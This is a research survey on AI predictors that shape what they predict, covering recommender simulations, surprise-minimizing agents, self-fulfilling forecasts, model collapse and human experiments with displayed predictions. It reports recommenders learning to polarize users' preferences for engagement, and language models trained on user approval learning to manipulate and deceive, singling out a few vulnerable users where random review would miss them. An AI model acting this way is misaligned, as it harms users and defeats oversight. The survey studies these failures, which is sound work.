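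Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3 on that recommendation. With 20 recommendations left, this increases total expected clicks if it raises the user's chance of clicking on each later left-wing article by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The centrist user served as a partial control. Recommendations had no discernible effect on this user's preferences, and the learned policy recommended articles that matched those preferences. This supports the interpretation that the algorithm showed the other users opposing articles to exploit its influence on them.

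Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then keeps to the source with the most clicks per recommendation. It earned a similar reward, so deliberately polarizing people may have added little reward. The comparison isn't decisive, because the alternative also showed a few opposing articles by chance and gained from the polarization they caused. When the researchers retrained the Q-learning system, it consistently returned to the tampering strategy. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, so the experiment is better evidence of which policy earns the most reward than of what a large commercial system would learn.

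These users became easier to satisfy but only slightly easier to predict. The model caps the chance of a click at 75%. If the strong-left user's chance rises from 40% to that cap, the recommender gets nearly twice as many clicks, but the lowest possible squared loss falls only from 0.24 to 0.19.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, tested a case closer to his claim. Each simulated user's tastes are a direction on a circle, and users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. Under the paper's settings, a user choosing between two equally common items, one a good match and one neutral, picks the better match 73% of the time at one point on the circle and 98% at another. A recommender that moves users to the second point makes them both easier to predict and more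 engaged.

The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. Users drift towards tastes they expect the available content to satisfy, so the recommender can change their tastes by changing what they expect to see.

Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender, which got no reward for later rounds, with one that maximized engagement over the whole session. The long-horizon recommender gathered users' tastes into one small region of the circle. The myopic one moved them towards the same region, but less strongly. Total engagement was 7.49 with the long-horizon recommender and 5.71 with the myopic one. Judged by users' original tastes, however, the items they chose were worth −0.08 in total with the long-horizon recommender and 1.99 with the myopic one.

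In simulation, a recommender learned to shift users' tastes without experimenting on them. Carroll and colleagues fitted a model of user behaviour to 7,500 recorded sessions and trained a long-horizon recommender only against that model. When they tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 6.40 on engagement but −1.24 when judged by the users' original tastes. The recorded sessions came from several recommenders, which helped the model learn how users respond to different content. A platform's own logs may contain similar variety.

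A penalty for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have had with random recommendations, cut engagement to 5.28, which is 30% below the unrestricted system's and also below the myopic one's. The value rose to 6.21 when judged by the users' original tastes.

Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on the incentive. They made the simulated users more predictable in some regions, and users can be moved there within a session. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find and use a way to make users more predictable if one exists, but it can't show whether one exists for real users.

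Some newer simulations use fewer preset rules for how users behave. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to play the users. After seeing recommendations only for action and horror films, 50 simulated users tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Their preferences changed, but this doesn't show that their next choices became easier to predict. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that modelling choices strongly affect what simulations find. It also describes research in which recommenders widen the range of things each person explores but concentrate total demand on fewer items. Total demand might then become easier to forecast while each individual becomes harder to predict.

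### Agents rewarded for a predictable world

In the recommender simulations, predictability is at most a means to clicks or accuracy. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) makes it the reward itself. The agent keeps a statistical model of the situations it has been in during an episode. After each action, it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability its model gave to the situation it reached. This is the logarithmic score from the discussion of probability forecasts, except that the agent can change what it is predicting.

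Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and no other reward learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. In Tetris, for example, new blocks keep falling and the board fills up unpredictably unless the player clears it, so an agent rewarded for a familiar board has to play well.

In one environment, enemies chase the agent through a maze with a safe room at the far end that they can't enter. The doors on the way are in different places in each episode, so the agent has to go through less familiar surroundings to reach a place where little changes. Berseth and colleagues report that their agents escaped the enemies.

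A common objection to surprise minimization is the "dark room" problem: an agent that only minimizes surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there. Berseth and colleagues accept that an agent in a static environment may find a similarly trivial way to keep its surroundings familiar. They reply that in many realistic environments, weather, opponents and accidents disrupt an agent that does nothing, so keeping things predictable takes skill. Related methods instead specify in advance which observations the agent should have. For example, an agent whose model predicts regular meals would be surprised to starve in a dark room.

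The reply defends surprise minimization as a way to learn skills, but the strategy could still do harm where people are part of the environment. A population that a predictor can easily keep in a fixed routine would be the social equivalent of a dark room. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) comes closer to that case. Transactive control uses prices to influence electricity demand. The paper added a small reward for predictability to an agent's usual energy reward, and simulated energy use became more consistent than with the usual reward alone.

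In both studies, the designers rewarded predictability. The results show that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can find ways to produce it, even when that means less reward in the early rounds. They don't show that a system rewarded for something else would do the same.

### Accurate forecasts of a bad outcome

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies how accurate prediction affects people whose choices depend on one another. In its game, each member of a group decides whether to cooperate by giving something up to help prevent a disaster. If too few cooperate, everyone risks losing what they have. A central predictor announces a prediction of who will cooperate, and people who trust it make whichever choice is best for themselves.

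Suppose ten people each have one unit, cooperation costs 0.2, and five cooperators are enough to prevent the disaster. With fewer than five, everyone faces a 40% risk of losing their unit. A person cooperates only if they expect exactly four others to do so, because their contribution prevents the disaster only in that case. If the predictor names five cooperators, those five cooperate, the others don't, and the average payoff is 0.9. If it predicts that nobody will cooperate, nobody does, and the average payoff is 0.6. Both predictions are correct, so a reward for accuracy doesn't favour the better outcome.

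Retraining usually leads to the worse outcome, in which nobody cooperates, because each new forecast copies the last round's behaviour. If the first forecast names six cooperators, everyone expects at least five others to contribute, so everyone defects. The retrained forecast is then that nobody will cooperate, and it remains correct from then on. If the first forecast names four, the six people expected to defect each see that their own contribution could decide whether the group succeeds. All six cooperate, the next forecast names those six, and everyone defects in the following round. The first forecast can name anywhere from zero to ten cooperators, but success lasts only if it names exactly five. Góis and colleagues prove that, in a fully connected group, retraining settles within two steps, and the chance of ending with no cooperation approaches certainty as the group grows.

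Accuracy and welfare can also conflict directly. Suppose three people stand in a chain, and each person's group consists of themselves and their neighbours. A group succeeds if at least two thirds of its members cooperate. The people at the ends each need their only neighbour's help, so all three groups succeed only if everyone cooperates. But if both ends cooperate, the middle person's group succeeds without them, so they have no reason to cooperate. A forecast that everyone will cooperate would therefore be false, and the only self-fulfilling forecast is that nobody will.

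Góis and colleagues also let people's trust depend on the predictor's past accuracy. In the chain, a predictor maximizing accuracy forecasts that everyone will defect. This forecast is always right, so trust approaches 100%. In simulations with 20 people, neural networks trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the required share of cooperators was only 20–30%. Networks trained for welfare achieved more cooperation but made less accurate forecasts. Training for welfare used the rules people followed to decide, which an operator of a real system would have to estimate.

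### Detecting influence that lowers the error

An operator who watches only the error rate may not notice that a deployed model's predictions are changing the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) calls this change "performative drift" and tests three detectors on simulated data in which predictions were self-fulfilling. One detector, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate increases, missed the drift in every scenario because the feedback reduced the error.

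Another detector checked the data itself for changes. With a model whose predictions caused drift, it found the drift reliably in most cases, but it couldn't distinguish drift caused by predictions from drift caused by something else. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore designed a third method, which assigns predictions in a checkerboard pattern. For a fixed period, it gives one label to cases in one range and another label to cases in the neighbouring range, then swaps the labels. If some kinds of case become more common whenever they receive a particular label, the prediction is probably the cause.

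The method tolerated most unrelated changes in the data, with a false-alarm rate between 0% and 20%. It worked well on drinking-water and loan data with artificial drift added, but failed on credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It also requires an operator to make some wrong predictions on purpose, which would be hard to justify in medicine or lending.

Timing also matters, because once a model has pushed the population as far as it will go, the data stop changing and there is little left to detect. The invented recommender that stopped pushing after 23 rounds would present the same problem. A positive test would show only that predictions affect the population, not that training favoured the model for its influence.

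### What different training procedures select

One-step supervised learning showed the least evidence of selecting for steering. Gradient descent on its own passed both of Krueger and colleagues' tests. Users of a predictor trained this way can still become more predictable without such selection, as in the collapsing news service.

Long-horizon reinforcement learning gave the clearest evidence, because its reward includes what people do later. Simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll and colleagues both produced systems that changed people's preferences to increase engagement. In each simulation, some change in preferences increased reward, could happen within a session and was regular enough for the algorithm to learn. Without such a change, a longer horizon gives the algorithm no extra way to increase its reward.

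Selecting among finished or partly trained models can also reward steering, as in the A/B test of the electricity forecasts. Developers may reward steering this way when they choose models by live metrics, the results they record while people use a service. They have a good reason to rely on live metrics, because tests on recorded data don't reliably predict how a recommender performs in use, as Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, a study with authors from Spotify. The study proposes a training method that copes better with the difference between recorded data and live use, and it doesn't claim that live testing selects for steering.

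Whether a live test could favor making users easier to predict depends on how the test is designed. Suppose the operator of the invented recommender from the previous section tries honest prediction on half of the users, pushes a narrow range of items to the other half, and keeps everyone in the same half. Honest prediction has the lower error rate in the first round, so an operator who looks only at that round would choose it, but pushing has the lower error rate from the second round on, and an operator who judges by the latest results would adopt it.

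If the operator instead reassigns users at random before every round, both halves contain the same mix of settled and unsettled people. Pushing then has an error rate two points higher than the other method in every round, because both methods benefit from the habits it creates. This works like context swapping and keeps the two populations from drifting apart. But it would also hide lasting benefits, such as a recommender helping people discover subjects they go on to enjoy, so an operator may have good reasons to keep people in the same group.

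In Krueger and colleagues' tests, large populations of learners failed more often because they were more likely to contain one that steered by accident. A company that compares two or three models is less likely to have one that steers by accident, but a designer may still produce a steering model by trying a narrower feed or a stronger push towards familiar items.

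## Experiments with language models that learn from a world they influence

A large language model starts out by learning to predict text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss on each token is the logarithmic loss from the bank example, with tens of thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

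This loss also can't fall below a minimum, which is the entropy of the text. If four tokens are equally likely to come next, no model can have an expected loss below 1.39. With two, the limit is 0.69. More uniform writing therefore lowers the loss even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose human text has an entropy of 3 per token and machine text an entropy of 2. On a web that is half machine-written, a model that can distinguish the two could reach a loss of about 2.5. A developer would see the loss fall on newly collected pages but not on an old test set of human text.

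Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for making text more uniform. Developers collect the text beforehand, and the model publishes nothing while it trains. Its writing reaches the web later and may lower a successor's loss, but by then the original model's training is over. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is hidden from the model. A developer could in principle reward this effect by selecting models according to their loss on new web text. But all the candidates would be tested on the same web, so a model that had made it more uniform would have lowered the other candidates' loss too.

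Language models probably influence the text their successors learn from. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified. That estimate is a projection, and it includes pages where AI changed only part of the text. The same source reports that AI text became about four times as common among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025.

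### Why copies of copies become more predictable

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the basic mechanism with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match the ten rolls. The new die can never land on 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time.

The same process makes a coin more predictable. Suppose someone estimates a coin's bias from ten tosses, makes a new coin with that bias, and repeats. The lowest attainable squared loss is q(1 − q), where q is the coin's probability of heads, and it falls by a tenth on average in each round. For a coin that starts out fair, it falls from 0.25 to an expected 0.087 after ten rounds, and eventually the coin always lands on the same side.

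Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this degeneration model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data. They prove that a distribution copied in this way must end up at a single outcome, and that the chance of ending at a given outcome equals its original probability. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time therefore ends up as all heads in nine repetitions out of ten and all tails in the tenth. A forecaster that steered a self-fulfilling coin to lower its loss would generally push it towards heads, because 90% is closer to certain heads than to certain tails. Copying makes the coin just as predictable, but doesn't make heads more common on average.

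Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on human text from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, and they trained the next model on this output. The published samples end with the ninth generation, which responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

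Perplexity on the original human-written test set rose over the generations. The researchers also used the first model, which was trained on real articles, to score the text that later models wrote. It assigned high probability to a growing share of that text, but very low probability to a growing tail. The later models were therefore worse at predicting human writing, while much of their own writing was easier to predict. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

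The method of generating text also contributed. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations it finds at each step, so every generation over-represented likely text. Beam search selects sentences that are probable under the current model, not models that make later text easier to predict.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports the same divergence in a 125-million-parameter GPT model that repeatedly learned from its own output, starting from WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. When the model trained only on synthetic data, the entropy of its output fell substantially and the output's diversity dropped almost to zero, while perplexity on held-out human text steadily worsened. Because a model's expected loss on text sampled from itself equals the entropy of its output, the model's loss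 on its own text fell as its loss on human text rose. When the researchers set the parameter that controls the amount of real data to 0.1, perplexity on human text kept improving.

### Keeping the original data

These experiments mostly replace old text with new text, but the web keeps much of both. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old text with keeping it. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. The table gives the loss on the original kind of story.

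| Model | First generation | Fourth, old data kept | Fourth, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampling mostly likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, about 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

With replacement, the loss of the small GPT-2 model reached 2.91 by the tenth generation, which means that its perplexity tripled from about 6 to 18. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the test measures fidelity to the original data and not to human writing.)

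Keeping the old data also gives later models more training data. To check whether quantity explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on the same amount of text, all generated by its predecessor. Its loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, lower than with ordinary replacement but still higher than at the start.

They explain the difference with a linear model. If each generation learns only from the last, the errors add up, and after ten generations the expected error is ten times the first generation's. If the data accumulate, the ith generation supplies only 1/i of the data when it joins, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. After ten generations it is 1.55, compared with 2.93 if every generation learns from a growing but wholly synthetic collection.

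But variety can still be lost when the error stays bounded. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, the generator that kept its old data continued to vary major features, but it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also gives a statistical analysis suggesting that, to avoid collapse, developers should use considerably less generated data than original data. The web may not meet that condition for long.

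Greater regularity doesn't have to make text worse, either. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which successive learners settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. Languages may become more regular in a similar way as each generation learns from the one before.

### When feedback amplifies the majority

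In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a web that grows by a mixture of human and model-made data. In their example, people have labelled two thirds of a set of photographs of health workers as nurses, though the workers could be either doctors or nurses. The model that makes the fewest errors labels all of them as nurses. If that model supplies 80% of all new labels and people supply the rest, the share of nurses in the data approaches 93%. The lowest attainable squared loss on the labels then falls from 0.22 to 0.06, although the workers' actual jobs are unchanged. A model that chose labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share of nurses at two thirds.

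Taori and Hashimoto prove that this kind of feedback can be stable forever. Suppose that training on any dataset of the initial size shifts a chosen statistic by at most δ from its value in that dataset. If larger datasets don't increase this shift, total amplification is at most δ divided by the human share of new data. When models produce 80% of new data, the limit is 5δ.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 20,000 sentences from a dataset of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. In each of 13 rounds, they added 5,000 sentences to the training data, including 4,000 that the current model had completed. They counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output. The average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling from the model's probabilities. Toxicity stayed at about 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search.

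These results measure the text's content rather than loss, so they don't show how much easier the text became to predict. A model's output can also be more stable even when its predictions are much less accurate. When the researchers deliberately overtrained the model, its final output under beam search averaged 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, but its perplexity on the test set rose from 32 to 599.

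In all these experiments, the models' output changed later data directly, without changing how people wrote. (The next section covers experiments with writing assistants, which test whether people's own writing becomes more alike.) More importantly for steering, no researcher rewarded or kept a model because its successors' data was easier to predict. A selection experiment would have several models write text, train a successor on each model's output, and copy the models whose successors had the lowest loss on newly written text. If text then narrowed faster than in lineages copied at random, selection would explain the difference.

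### Rewards that pass through the user

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for what people do in response to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A reviewer who read 30 random conversations would probably see none with a vulnerable user. Further safety training, or using a second model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings and backfired in others.

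This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to find and use ways to influence people when its reward depends on their reactions. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would learn to make people more predictable. The reward was approval, which can rise without making users more predictable, and the researchers decided which simulated users the model could influence.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

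Language models that forecast news events come closer to the report's question because they are rewarded directly for accuracy. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, the model received headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was the quadratic score. After further training on 100,000 generated questions, the average of seven forecasts had a loss of 0.190 on new questions, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.151 for the market price.

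Later work lets the model find its own evidence. In *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model searches old news, reads articles and runs calculations on several dates before each event's outcome is known. Training rewards each forecast only for its own score, not for making later forecasts more accurate. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent on 2,113 questions, with filters to remove information from after the forecast date. Its loss on 265 new questions was 0.254, slightly below the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. However, always answering 50% would have done slightly better, with a loss of 0.25. The market's forecasts, which the researchers hid from the agent, had a loss of 0.189.

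None of these forecasters could affect the events that determined its reward, because those events were over before training began. The trades that Turtel and colleagues used to estimate profits were hypothetical, so they couldn't move a price either. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe the outcomes in their training data as independent of the model and say they did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment. In the terms used for the bank run, the response function was flat during training, so the scoring rule rewarded honesty.

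Some of the forecasters nevertheless moved towards certainty. The 2025 model was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several forecasts for a question, scores them against the outcome, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. A standard version of GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. With that division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that training on outcomes can produce extreme forecasts, and suggests remedies such as stopping training early.

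Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of the division. When an event has an 80% chance and a large group of forecasts is clustered around 80%, two forecasts that differ by 0.01 have scores that differ by about 0.004 if the event happens and by 0.016 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread makes both differences count equally, which removes most of the extra penalty for a confident mistake. By their formula, training then pushes the forecasts toward odds of about 16 to 1, or 94%, instead of the correct 4 to 1. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the target rises to about 64 to 1.

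When an event's chance is fixed at 80%, exaggerating it to 94% raises a forecaster's expected loss from 0.16 to about 0.18. A forecaster that influences events also exaggerates, but doing so lowers its loss.

### What would change if the forecasts were public

A developer could train a forecaster on live questions and publish its forecasts before the events. Reinforcement learning might then reward the forecaster for steering those events. With GRPO, whether it does depends on how many outcomes the developer observes.

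In the earlier example, 60% is the only accurate public forecast, and raising the forecast by ten points raises the event's chance by four points. The forecast with the lowest loss is 80%, which leads to a 68% chance. Suppose GRPO samples both forecasts and the developer publishes 80%. Scored against the same outcome, the 80% forecast has an expected loss of 0.232 and the 60% forecast has one of 0.224, so training favours 60%. If the developer publishes 60% instead, the expected losses are 0.28 and 0.24, so training still favours 60%. Publishing 80% makes the event more predictable, but both forecasts benefit from this, so the benefit cancels when GRPO compares them.

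If the developer publishes each forecast to a separate group of readers, and each group has its own outcome, the 80% forecast has a loss of 0.232 and the 60% forecast a loss of 0.24, so training favours the exaggerated 80% forecast. Training would also favour it if the algorithm compared each score with a fixed baseline instead of with other forecasts of the same outcome.

None of the forecasting experiments above ran the direct test that these calculations suggest. Researchers could recruit or simulate many separate groups of readers who respond to forecasts as in this example, and train copies of one language model under three conditions. In the first, nobody would see the forecasts, and the event's chance would stay at 60%. In the second, each group would see one forecast, and that group's outcome would determine the score of every forecast in the sample. In the third, every sampled forecast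 would go to its own group. If only the third condition moved forecasts from 60% towards 80% and lowered the loss, the researchers would have evidence that training had selected the model for its influence, because general overconfidence would appear in all three conditions.

Such a test would need about 11,000 outcomes for each of the two forecasts to reliably detect the difference between a loss of 0.24 and one of 0.232. The total is roughly ten times the number of questions on which Afifi and colleagues trained their agent. A stronger reaction to the forecast would greatly reduce the number of outcomes needed. If each ten points on the forecast added five points to the event's chance, the best forecast would be 100%, with a loss of 0.20, and about 830 outcomes for each forecast would be enough.

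## Experiments with people who are shown predictions

If researchers randomly choose who sees a high prediction and who sees a low one or none, any systematic difference in what the groups do is an effect of the prediction. They can use that difference to estimate the slope of a real response function, whereas the calculations in earlier sections used an assumed slope. If they also record how well the predictions matched people's behaviour, they can tell whether responding to the predictions made people easier to predict.

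### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many recommenders display the rating they expect a user to give. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) altered these predictions and found that users tended to rate towards the displayed number, whether or not it was accurate. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes the experiments, which took place on MovieLens, a film recommendation site the researchers had built. When users re-rated films, their ratings mostly matched their earlier ones, but skewed predictions shifted ratings in the direction of the skew, sometimes from negative to positive.

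*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) measured how far seeing a predicted rating moves people's own ratings toward it. In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw a made-up rating that was presented as a recommender's prediction for them.

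| Prediction on the screen | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5 stars, before the episode | 3.48 |
| 4.5 stars, after the episode | 3.43 |
| 4.5 stars, before, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5 stars, before, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 |
| 1.5 stars, after the episode | 2.88 |
| 1.5 stars, before the episode | 2.78 |

Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, ratings in the high and low groups differed by 0.70 stars, or 0.71 standard deviations. The predictions were three stars apart, so ratings moved by about 0.23 stars for each star of prediction. This is close to the slope of 0.25 in the earlier coin example.

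The prediction had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, so it can't have worked only by changing how much they enjoyed the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it probably acts while people are deciding on their rating. A recommender trained on such ratings would treat the prediction's influence as information about people's taste.

Describing the system as unreliable seemed to weaken the effect. The gap between the ratings of people shown high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25, which was not statistically significant. (The researchers report the smaller gap as 0.16 standard deviations, but their means and standard deviations imply about 0.27.) However, with groups of about 30, the shrinkage could easily be due to chance. The later journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), nevertheless concludes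 that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, and reports that the effect is linear over a range of alterations.

The second study used a real recommender to predict each person's rating of a show they had not seen. The researchers displayed the prediction unchanged, raised by 1.5 stars or lowered by 1.5 stars, or they hid it. Ratings were 0.52 stars (0.53 standard deviations) higher in the raised group than in the lowered group, a slope of about 0.17 stars per star of change in the displayed prediction.

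In this study, showing people an unaltered prediction apparently didn't make it more accurate. The reported averages imply a mean squared gap between prediction and rating of about 0.94 when people saw the unaltered prediction and 0.90 when they saw none. If everyone had moved 17% of the way from their own opinion to the prediction, the gap would have fallen to about 0.62. Average ratings moved with the prediction, but individual ratings remained just as scattered around it. Each group had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

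A predictor scored on accuracy would have scored worse by exaggerating. When the system displayed a rating 1.5 stars too high, the mean squared gap between the displayed rating and the one people gave was about 2.2. People's ratings moved towards the false prediction, but not nearly far enough to make it true.

Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect manipulated predictions. According to Innovations Report, users were less satisfied with an inaccurate system and lost trust in it over time. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting ratings after predictions had biased them was very problematic, probably because the effect differs between users and items. Some ways of displaying predictions reduced the bias at the time of rating.

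### Writing with suggestions

A predictive keyboard displays guesses about the next word, and the writer can accept one with a tap. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked people to caption pictures with and without these suggestions. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted, so displaying predictions did make people's behaviour easier for the system to predict. However, the keyboard also made accepting a prediction easier than typing something else, whereas displaying a predicted film rating does not make that rating easier to enter than any other.

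Experiments with large language models have mostly measured how similar people's writing becomes. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more like one another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared 118 participants from India and the United States. AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

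Similarity is related to predictability, but two stories may share a plot and still be as hard to predict word by word as two stories with different plots. A direct test would compare a language model's loss on the assisted and unassisted texts, using a model that had supplied none of the suggestions. It would also have to account for sentences that participants copied from the assistant, because those would lower the loss even if nothing else in their writing had changed.

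### Forecasts that keep voters at home

A forecast can change behaviour without making itself come true. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. In its hypothetical Senate race, an 87% chance of winning corresponded to a vote share of 55%. Respondents who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6%.

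The researchers then tested behaviour in a game with 1,171 people. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and, according to the instructions, raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that supposedly came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had chosen its numbers at random.

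Players voted less often as the forecast chance of winning moved away from 50%. Compared with a 50% chance, a 70% chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect precisely.

Whether lower turnout changes the result depends on who stays at home. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the direction of the forecast mattered. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the forecast changes behaviour but not the winner. If mostly the favourite's supporters stay at home, the forecast shrinks the favourite's lead and makes the race harder to call. A 51–49 lead disappears if about 4% of the leader's supporters don't vote and everyone on the other side does.

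Westwood and colleagues think something like this may have happened in 2016, when forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton and the websites that published them had left-leaning audiences. The game can't establish that, because its players gave up a dollar to vote in a made-up contest and presumably felt less duty to a team they had just joined than citizens feel in a real election.

Elections also offer little opportunity to select forecasters for steering the outcome. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to judge forecasters by their results.

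### A sure dollar and a predicted choice

Viewers and voters saw a prediction before they acted. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) instead tested what people do when they know an AI system has predicted their choice but don't know what it predicted. They ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical thought experiment.

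Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Participants know the prediction is already final. Taking both boxes therefore pays $1 more than taking box B alone, whatever the AI predicted. But someone who believes the AI can predict their choice may treat that choice as evidence of what is in the box. If the AI is right with probability p, box B alone seems to be worth 3p dollars and both boxes 1 + 3(1 − p). On this reasoning, taking box B alone is better if p is above two thirds.

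The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported a related experiment in 1992, with 20 points in one box and possibly 250 in the other. At those stakes, the predictor's accuracy, p, only has to exceed 54% for people who take just the uncertain box to earn more points on average. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disputes that this experiment was a genuine Newcomb problem, partly because participants may have felt that they had to decide quickly. Naito and Shirado made the sure reward a larger share of the total at stake and gave participants no information about the AI's accuracy. The AI was fictitious, and no algorithm predicted anyone's choice.

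The first two studies compared the AI with a random device that filled box B, and paid participants according to their choices. In the third, people said what they would do in imagined situations. For example, they decided whether to accept an interview elsewhere after a company had predicted their decision. The last column is a new calculation of the lowest expected squared loss for a predictor that can't tell participants apart.

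| Study and condition | Gave up the sure reward | Lowest attainable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1: random wheel | 26.0% | 0.19 |
| 1: AI | 41.0% | 0.24 |
| 2: random generator | 15.3% | 0.13 |
| 2: AI, no conversation | 45.0% | 0.25 |
| 2: AI, after a conversation | 42.0% | 0.24 |
| 3: no predictor | 10.6% | 0.09 |
| 3: AI | 26.7% | 0.20 |
| 3: human expert | 36.6% | 0.23 |

Across the first two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. In the second study, the share who did rose by a factor of about 2.8. The odds rose in both studies, by a factor of about 2.0 in the first and 4.3 in the second. That difference is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so the combined figure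 is an average of two rather different results.

Naito and Shirado estimate that taking box B alone reduced earnings by 10.7–42.9%. In the AI groups, 42.9% of people made this choice. If the box is full, each of them gets $3 instead of $4, which gives the lower limit. If it is empty, each gets nothing instead of $1, which gives the upper limit.

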